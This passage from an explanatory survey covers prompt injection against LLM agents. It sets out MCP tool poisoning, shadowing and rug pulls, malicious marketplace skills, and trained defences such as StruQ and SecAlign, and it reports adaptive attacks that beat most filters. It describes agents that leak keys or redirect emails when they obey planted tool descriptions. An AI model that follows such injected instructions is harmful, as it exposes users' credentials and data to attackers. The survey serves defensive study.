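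Answering from each passage separately is less useful when a question requires facts from several passages, a case that Xiang and colleagues leave for future work. Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG with a small Llama model on HotpotQA, which contains many such questions. A single planted text still succeeded half the time, compared with 27% of the time on Natural Questions.

Voting also works only if the true answer appears in more passages than the false one. This is often the case in a web search, because many sites repeat the same fact, but an agent may have saved a supplier's account number only once. In the first example, the agent retrieved two entries. One gave the false number and the other gave only a payment date, so the false number would have won the vote.

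## From April 2025: tool descriptions and tool suppliers as a way in

An attacker who cannot reach an agent's training data or memory can publish a useful-looking tool and wait for someone to install it. This became easier after Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, because a supplier could write a tool once and offer it to any agent that follows the standard. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single directory listed more than 18,000 MCP servers about a year later.

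### How a supplier's text reaches the model

MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs a separate client to manage the connection to each server. A server is a separate program that provides tools and runs on the same computer or elsewhere.

When the firm's invoice agent connects to an accounting server, the client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the parameters it takes, often with a description of each parameter. The host puts this text into the model's context alongside the tool descriptions from every other connected server. If the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which runs the code and returns a result.

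Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that a tool's supplier can influence the model through the tool's description as the model plans, through the parameter descriptions as it fills in values, and through the results. The MCP standard does not limit the length or content of a description or require the client to check it.

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model cannot check a tool's description because it never sees the tool's code. If the description says that a tool files invoices, the model cannot tell whether the code does that, or what else it does.

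### The disclosure of April 2025

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning and warned that users usually do not see the full tool descriptions that the model reads. The security company demonstrated the attack on Cursor with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files first, pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter, explain the arithmetic at length and not mention the files. One file held credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was a key for logging in to remote computers.

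The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full parameters, so the user could approve an addition without seeing the key included in the call.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that the mail tool had to send all emails to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, because one tool's description alters how the agent uses another.

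The third problem was the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. Some clients ask for approval only when a tool is installed, but the server's owner can replace the description later. An owner could offer a harmless tool, wait until people had installed it and then add a shadowing instruction. The malicious server might never appear in the agent's visible log.

Invariant Labs gave no success rates, so its demonstrations prove only that the attacks were possible. Willison saw the underlying problem as unchanged since 2022: "LLMs will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Clients were slow to add checks. Huang and colleagues tested seven and found that five did not screen tool descriptions for malicious text. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter before a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, and people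 who approve many calls a day tend to stop reading them.

### Why a poisoned tool need never run

Every tool description is already in the prompt, so a false rule in one description can make the model call a different tool. That call looks normal in a log because it goes to a tool the user trusts, and it uses that tool's permissions, which a newly installed tool might not have. Asking the user to approve each use of the tool with the false description gives no protection if the attack doesn't need to run that tool.

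Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested this kind of attack on 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. With help from language models, they wrote poisoned tools to place beside the real ones, using three templates:

- The poisoned tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and its description requires the agent to read a private file first.
- It poses as a background check that must come before an ordinary action, such as creating a file.
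- It changes a parameter in a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email.

The templates account for 224, 548 and 725 cases, or 1,497 in total, although the paper's abstract gives 1,348. An attack counted as a success only if the agent requested a legitimate tool to do the harm, and as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, with a high of 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Changing a parameter worked best, at 46.7%, probably because the agent still calls the tool the user's request requires. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool, so a failed attack did not always mean the agent had resisted.

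Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, written for tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. A tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description sits among many others and must state when its instruction applies. Tests of one kind of injection are therefore a poor measure of resistance to the other.

### Does capability make a model easier to poison?

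Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a reasoning step.

| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
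| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. The effect of size is much less clear, because the 14-billion-parameter model was harder to mislead than the smallest one, and the largest was harder than the 32-billion-parameter one.

Shaikh and Montaruli's newer results weaken the link further. They tested 18 models in July 2026 and published the results that November. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded against each of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 14.5% against the older Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% with Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% with Mistral Large 3. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest rate, 49.7%.

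How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than how capable the model is. But the researchers based their attacks on published techniques, and some models may have learned to recognise those in particular. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 recognised the injection but carried it out anyway.

### What the software around the model contributes

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested whether frameworks, the libraries developers use to connect models to tools, offer any protection. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through 11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface, which made 9,720 combinations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run. They planted a secret in a file and set up a server that recorded anything it received.

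Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict. The secret reached the server in 255 cases, about 3% of the total. The 3% figure understates the danger, because in many other cases the agent called one of the attacker's tools, which recorded the call in this test but sent nothing on.

Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none inspected tool descriptions for malicious text. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked attackers' copies of legitimate tools. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed.

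Huang and colleagues had concluded that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model behaved differently in different clients. Their experiment could not establish this, since six of their seven clients ran the same model. They also tested clients such as Cursor, which are finished applications with their own approval dialogs, while the other study tested frameworks, which are components that developers build on.

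Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports from the framework study with four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that Microsoft's documentation describes such servers as trusted. That answer is fair when a firm uses a server it wrote itself, but not when an employee found the server in a public directory.

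### Better descriptions for attackers

The poisoned tools in MCPTox followed fixed templates. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of poisoned tool descriptions. One model proposes several descriptions, a second checks whether each looks malicious, and a third tries them on sample requests. The first model then uses the results to improve its next attempt. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights or the victim's actual requests.

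Li and colleagues tested their method on the 548 MCPTox cases in which a poisoned tool poses as a background check. It raised attack success from 45% to 78% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 60% to 83% on o1-mini, but made almost no difference on DeepSeek-R1. In the most favourable setting, detectors flagged only 0.3% of the poisoned tools. The headline result, a rise from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5, is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues had reported only 1.2% for that model on the basic version of the same template. The two test setups must have differed in some important way.

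A supplier can also mislead a model without giving it a harmful instruction. Ye and colleagues cite ToolHijacker, which searches for wording that makes a model choose the attacker's tool over its rivals. In their example from real servers, Context7 and Exa both look up programming documentation, but Exa's supplier promised the highest quality in the tool's description and urged models to use it for any task involving code. A model could then choose Exa even when the user had asked for Context7.

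Ye and colleagues classify this as implicit tool poisoning, though it is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. Neither contains much that a filter for malicious instructions would detect. The user may still pay for a service, or send data to a company, that they did not choose.

### Poisoning over a long task

Most of these tests examine a response to a single request, but an agent may work through many rounds. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 20-round task and a malicious tool that posed as a translator. The tool's description contained an instruction to use it whenever garbled text appeared, which the researchers placed at a different round in each set of runs. The attack failed from the start on the small Qwen-2.5-7B model. On the 72-billion-parameter version, it sometimes worked in early rounds, but its success rate soon fell almost to zero.

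The models seemed to lose the connection between the garbled text and the instruction as the context grew. When Zhou and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a few words about corrupted text, the small model called the tool in roughly 90% or more of runs in every round. Their attack, SEAL, uses a search much like the 2023 suffix search to find garbled text that makes the model produce those words by itself.

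In seven shorter scenarios with Qwen-2.5-7B, SEAL succeeded 33 to 100% of the time, compared with 0 to 33% for simple poisoning. But on Llama-3.1-8B, simple poisoning succeeded 40 to 100% of the time, so a developer cannot rely on attacks fading as a task goes on. The samples were small. For example, one scenario lasted seven rounds, which left only six places to put the trigger. Triggers from the small models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This version of the attack is harder than ordinary tool poisoning because the attacker must both supply the tool and plant the garbled text where the agent will read it.

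### Skills and packages that agents install

A skill gives a supplier even more scope for attack than an MCP description does. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a skill as a package with a main instruction file, programs and other material, which the agent loads in stages as it needs them. The supplier therefore provides both the text that guides the model and code that may run on the user's computer. People can publish skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, much as programmers share software packages.

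Attackers soon did so in bulk. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by Cisco that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, about a fifth of all skills there. *Technical Report* (2026) analysed an earlier copy of the marketplace and confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, including some that installed malware or stole data. The researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged, and they saw attackers republish the same skill under new names.

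Other counts are far lower. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. One actor, who impersonated known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid a harmful payload inside apparently legitimate functions.

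These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a campaign can flood one marketplace and leave others nearly clean. Broader definitions produce much higher numbers. *SkillProbe* cites an audit in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. Similarly, Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 7.2% had general security flaws and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning.

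*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. The skills had aims familiar from other malicious software, such as stealing passwords and files, but disguised them in a new way. A skill runs while the agent is working on the user's task, so the attacker can present password theft as setting up a login, or file collection as synchronising the agent's context. One skill set itself to run at the start of the agent's sessions, so it could run again without changing the computer's startup settings.

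A tool with an accurate description can still contain harmful code. Suppose an accounting tool files invoices, as described, but also sends a copy of each one to the tool supplier's server. The model makes the call the employee wanted. Training it to resist injected instructions cannot help, because this attack doesn't use any.

### Which defence meets which attack

The table compares five defences that act before a tool runs.

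| Attack | Scan the description | Rewrite it from the code | Compare it with the code | Pin it with a hash | Check the supplier's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Catches some | Removes them | Catches most | No help | No help |
| Exaggerated claims | Seldom catches them | Removes most | Catches some | No help | No help |
| Description changed after approval | Catches some, if repeated | Works if repeated | Works if repeated | Detects the change | No help if the supplier signs the change |
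| Harmful code behind an honest description | No help | Little help | Little help | No help | No help |
| Impostor using a known supplier's name | No help | No help | No help | No help | Detects it |

Scanning tool descriptions is the defence that takes the fewest resources. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned a related tool. It missed instructions phrased as company policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters, and it could not catch attacks in a tool's results. An attacker can also test a description against a scanner before publishing it, as Li and colleagues did with their detector model.

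Marketplaces scan skills too. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub flags 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Either many skills are malicious or the scanners raise many false alarms. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

TRUSTDESC discards the supplier's description of a tool and writes a new one. It isolates the code that the tool uses, removes comments and shortens long names, since an attacker could hide claims in either. A model describes what the remaining code does. An agent then tests the description's claims on small tasks, and the system deletes any that turn out false.

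With the new descriptions, an agent completed an average of 87.7% of 208 tasks, compared with 84.1% with the originals. Each description cost about 1.3 cents to generate with Gemini 3 Flash. The new descriptions contained none of the malicious or misleading wording from seven published attacks. Ye and colleagues also had a model rename a tool's functions over 15 rounds to make the tool sound better than an equivalent one. Agents chose the renamed tool 45% to 67% of the time, where 50% would be chance, and the rate did not rise steadily.

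TRUSTDESC needs a tool's source code and relies on other scanners to detect malicious code. Ye and colleagues justify this reliance by arguing that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools. The campaigns on skill marketplaces suggest that this assumption is no longer safe, at least for skills.

Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, keep the original description but have a model summarise the code and look for disagreements between the two. On 377 poisoned and 126 harmless tools, the best version classified 93.8% correctly. It missed about 4% of the poisoned tools and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. A model that saw only the descriptions caught every poisoned tool but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones.

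Three-quarters of the tools in this test were malicious, far more than is normal. If 10 of 1,000 tools in a directory were poisoned, the same error rates would produce about 126 false alarms and at most 10 real detections. The method also requires source code, which is often unavailable for remote servers. It mainly looks for claims in the description that the code does not support, so it may miss code that does more than the description states. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful tool with a truthful description would pass.

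Pinning detects changes to a tool description after the user has approved it. The client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and raises an alarm if the hash later changes. This would stop the rug pull that Invariant Labs described, but it doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. The owner of a remote server can also change the tool's code without changing its description, and the hash will still match.

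Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a wider system of identities for MCP. A registry would admit only verified users, agents, tools and servers, both ends of a connection would prove their identities, and logs would record every important action. They illustrate the design with examples but do not measure how many attacks it prevents. The design should help most against impersonation, which the busiest actor in *Do Not Mention This to the User* relied on. It would also help investigators trace a malicious tool to its supplier and find that supplier's other tools.

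A signature proves which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it is no evidence that the code is harmless. A supplier whose accounting tool copies every invoice to its own server can register under its real name and sign the code, and the signature will be valid each time a firm installs the tool.

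## Up to October 2025: trained and filtering defences, and the tests that broke them

A signature or a scan protects only one route into an agent, so an attacker can use another. Whatever the route, a planted instruction has no effect unless the model follows it. From early 2024, several groups of researchers therefore tried to change the model itself so that it would ignore instructions planted in emails, memories, tool descriptions or anywhere else.

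### The case for repairing the model

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) modelled its defence against prompt injection on fixes for earlier injection flaws. Early payphones carried the caller's voice and the network's commands on one line, so a phone hacker could make free calls with a toy whistle that produced the tone for one of those commands. Engineers fixed this by separating commands from speech, and database programmers later did much the same with parameterised queries. Chen and colleagues wanted an equivalent for language models, in which an interface takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs and the model is trained to obey only the instruction. They argued that such a model would be immune to prompt injection, and offered StruQ as a first step towards it.

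Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) similarly argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that language models treated a stranger's text as if it had the highest privileges, whereas an operating system gives ordinary programs fewer privileges than its kernel.

Training the model to resist attacks also has practical advantages. A developer does it once, and every application built on the model benefits. The model can also continue the user's task during an attack, whereas a filter that raises an alarm usually stops the work.

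### Ranked sources of authority

The instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's system message first, the user's message second and tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, and ignore one that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. If it can't ignore the instruction, it should refuse to continue.

To create training examples for instructions that fit, Wallace and colleagues had another language model write requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish. They spread the parts over different ranks and trained their model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that don't fit, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. To get harder examples, they also used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to plant confusing instructions in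 search results.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared the result with a version trained without it. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. General abilities hardly changed, but the model refused harmless requests more often in two tests built to resemble attacks. OpenAI later deployed the method in GPT-4o mini. Wallace and colleagues warned that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

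The training used a simpler rule for web pages and tool outputs, which was that the model should never follow any instruction in them. Like any strict separation of instructions from data, this also blocks instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

Ranking sources also gives attackers a reason to forge the labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that once a model has learned to trust a privileged label, any text with that label gains influence, so labels must be correct for the system to be secure. The number of ranks has also stayed small. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains five levels, no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four.

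### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ has only two ranks, instruction and data, but it protects the boundary between them. Before the input reaches the model, a program marks each part with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, repeating until none are left. The deletion targets forged markers, which let an attacker fake the end of one task and the start of another. They were the best handwritten attack on an undefended model, succeeding 96% of the time.

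Chen and colleagues built the training set from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, half of which they left unchanged. In the other half, they changed only the examples that came with separate data. They inserted an instruction from elsewhere in the collection into that data, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

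The tests used small Llama and Mistral models and 208 requests with a planted instruction to print a certain word. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the models remained about as useful as before. When another language model kept rewriting the planted instruction, the attack succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. The automated suffix search from 2023 succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

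Some of the same researchers blamed StruQ's training objective in *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). It rewards the right answer but never shows the model which answer to avoid. In a two-label classifier, raising the probability of one label lowers the other's, but a language model has so many possible replies that making the right one more likely may do little to suppress the one the attacker wants.

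SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input $x$ with an injection, the desirable reply $y_w$ and the undesirable reply $y_l$. In one example the instruction asks for a program that tests for prime numbers, and the data ends with a stray question about whether dinosaurs exist. The program is $y_w$, and the statement that dinosaurs are extinct is $y_l$. Both replies come from the original collection, so nobody has to write attacks or label answers. The training minimises

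$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $g(y)$ measures how much more likely the training has made reply $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than it did before this training.

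Handwritten attacks on SecAlign never succeeded. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign trained models only on simple injections, but surprisingly, they also resisted much more elaborate ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a hint that secure language models might be possible. By late 2024, trained defences looked like the most promising answer to prompt injection.

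### Filters, guards and committees

A firm that rents its model cannot retrain it, but it can add filters around it. Yu and colleagues describe classifiers that detect suspicious patterns in the input's embedding, small models that detect harmful requests, and larger models, such as ShieldLM, fine-tuned to judge safety.

A guard model can also check what the agent is about to do. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from rules in plain language, for example that administrative staff may not see patients' diagnoses. The guard reads the rules, the user's request and the agent's log, and plans how to check whether the agent is following the rules. It then turns the plan into code, whose result decides whether the action goes ahead. Running code makes the final check more reliable than a model's direct judgement, provided the guard has translated the rules correctly.

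GuardAgent judged over 98% of cases correctly on a test of access to hospital records and over 83% on a test of six rules for web shopping and travel. Both tests used ordinary requests, some of which broke a rule, and neither included attempts to deceive the guard. An attacker might be able to tamper with the agent's log, which the guard reads, or with the guard's own stored examples, which it learns from.

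In other designs, several models criticise one another's reasoning until they agree, or a reviewer corrects the agent's answer. In AutoDefense, small models take different roles in checking the answer for signs of a jailbreak. Models tend to share weaknesses, so an attack that deceives one is more likely to deceive the next. Three checkers that each miss 10% of attacks are therefore likely to all miss more than the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

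### Missed attacks and false alarms

Every filter has to balance missed attacks against false alarms, and this is harder when the filter protects an agent, because agents read so much. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless tool results and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a task with 18 harmless results is $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to compare how much a GPT-4o agent was impaired by a detector that stops the agent and by filters that delete only the suspicious words.

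| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 47% | 34.7% |
| Detector that blocks the agent | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Delete text that looks malicious | 79% | 54% | 21.9% |
| Delete any instruction to an AI (CommandSans) | 77% | 64% | 3.5% |

The blocking detector stopped every attack, but it also stopped nearly all of the agent's work. CommandSans did better by checking only whether an instruction addresses an AI system, which is easier than judging whether it is malicious. It leaves instructions meant for human readers in place. Das and colleagues chose a small model that cannot follow instructions, so that an attacker cannot order it to report nothing.

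However, CommandSans may miss a planted instruction written as if it were meant for an employee. This test also used a fixed attack text, which anyone designing a defence could study beforehand.

### July 2025: 1.8 million attempts

Two publications in July 2025 reported results from attacks that were not fixed in advance. One of them, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran that spring. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

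The competitors could attack directly, through the chat, or indirectly, through material that the agent read.

| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are averages per session; the overall rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Competitors chose where to focus their effort, so the comparison is not controlled, but the nearly fivefold gap fits the argument that safety training does little against an ordinary request from the wrong person.

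The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt, the attacks broke 20 to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they broke nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. More capable models were only slightly harder to break on average, with many exceptions. Several common techniques imitated trusted content, such as a new system message, the model's own earlier reasoning or the start of a new session.

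Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked StruQ and SecAlign. They found that the earlier suffix search had failed against SecAlign because the gradients it followed were hardly a better guide than random substitutions. Its low success rates were therefore due as much to a weak search as to a strong model. Their own method uses the network's internal attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. It searches for text that shifts the model's attention to the planted instruction and away from everything else.

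With up to 25 extra tokens before or after the instruction, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on SecAlign's Mistral model and 57% on its Llama 3 model. The attack requires the model's weights and the full prompt, which attackers often don't have. But the attack success rates of 1% and 8% reported for SecAlign assumed an attacker with the same access.

### October 2025: twelve defences and an attacker who moves second

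Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to defences across the field in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had spent a decade breaking defences for image recognition.

Let $S(d, a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. A static benchmark measures it for one fixed attack, $a_0$, but the defender needs to know the worst case:

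$$S(d, a_0) \le \max_a S(d, a)$$

A low success rate for one attack is almost no evidence that a stronger attack would also fail, whereas a single attack with a high success rate shows that the defence is not robust. Testing therefore cannot prove a defence robust. The best evidence it can provide is that serious attempts to break the defence failed. Yu and colleagues had also called for dynamic tests in March 2025, but most published defences were still evaluated with fixed attacks or with general search methods that nobody had adapted to them.

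Nasr and colleagues' attacks all follow one loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

- A gradient search picks replacement tokens using the model's internals, as in 2023.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets five tries per session with feedback, and the researchers update its weights after many sessions.
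- In evolutionary search, one language model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another grades the results, for up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

They chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and gave the reinforcement learning attacker the description of the defence from the paper that proposed it.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success |
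|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task; 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the others defend against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks text as trusted or untrusted. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeed 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign.

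Each defence failed in a way that followed from its design. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, so the successful attacks presented the malicious step as something the request required. Successful attacks on StruQ imitated a system message. Filters look for text meant to override instructions, so they missed text that read like a routine office procedure.

MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON attributes them to the tool results. The search for attacks got past this check by finding instructions that took effect only in the first run. DataSentinel first gives a model a dummy task to test whether the incoming text stops the model from completing it. The attack on DataSentinel did not interfere with the dummy task and instead redefined the terms of the real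 one.

In the most quoted result, the attack success rate against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% comes from spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, which by itself let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks already worked fairly often.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
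|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

At least one human competitor succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of them.

### Does a costly attack leave a defence useful?

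A defender can reply that few real attackers get 800 tries and see the filter's confidence after each one. An attack that takes days and leaves hundreds of failed attempts in a log may not be worth it for a few invoices. On this view, a filter is still worth using even if a skilled attacker can beat it.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked only whether a defence can be broken, and left open how much computation that takes. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation, as in cryptography, but not because it would take a cluster of ordinary graphics processors a day. They also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

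Their figures give the reply some support. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries needed on Gemini, though 46 is still a small number. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, but the researchers expect that a larger search budget would close the gap. The July competition also showed that attacks transfer, so many people can reuse the result of one person's search.

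For every defence it tested, the study refutes the claim that low scores on fixed attacks show robustness. It does not show that training can never work. In image recognition, training produced real robustness when engineers searched for new attacks against the model throughout the process, whereas StruQ and SecAlign used injections prepared in advance. The researchers did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed.

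### AutoDojo: a cheaper adaptive test

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) objected that Nasr and colleagues' test is hard to repeat because people helped create many of its attacks. They built an automatic test with a much weaker attacker, which is not told which defence is running and receives only each injection's success rate. A language model reviews the earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new injection. It gets six rounds, and each injection has to work across several user requests.

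On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. The switch from fixed attacks to AutoDojo's also raised the rate for DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections, from 12.6% to 33.4%, and for Protect AI from 7.2% to 15.4%. A low rate on the fixed attack was sometimes due to the model rather than the defence. That attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases without any protection, so every filter tested with that model appeared highly effective.

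Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, so PIGuard still prevented nearly half of the attacks that would have succeeded. This result supports the defenders' reply better than anything in the 2025 study, because this attacker has realistic resources. But on every model, PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, since they also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

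Filters helped less when the user let a document decide what the agent should do. AutoDojo got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. An extra task in such a document looks like ordinary content, so a filter has little to detect. Defences that restricted the agent's actions did much better on these requests because they do not depend on recognising the planted text.

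## 2025 to 2026: limits enforced outside the model

From 2025, more researchers designed agents on the assumption that filters will sometimes miss an attack and trained models will sometimes fail to resist it. A planted email may cause the reasoning core to try to forward every invoice, but a separate program can block the call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) identifies this program as a reference monitor, an idea from the computer security of the early 1970s. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

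These limits make agents less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off. An agent that chooses its own steps can adapt to what it finds, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to redirect.

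### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

The idea of splitting an agent in two came from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model has the tools and receives only the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers under names that the privileged model can use without reading the answers themselves.

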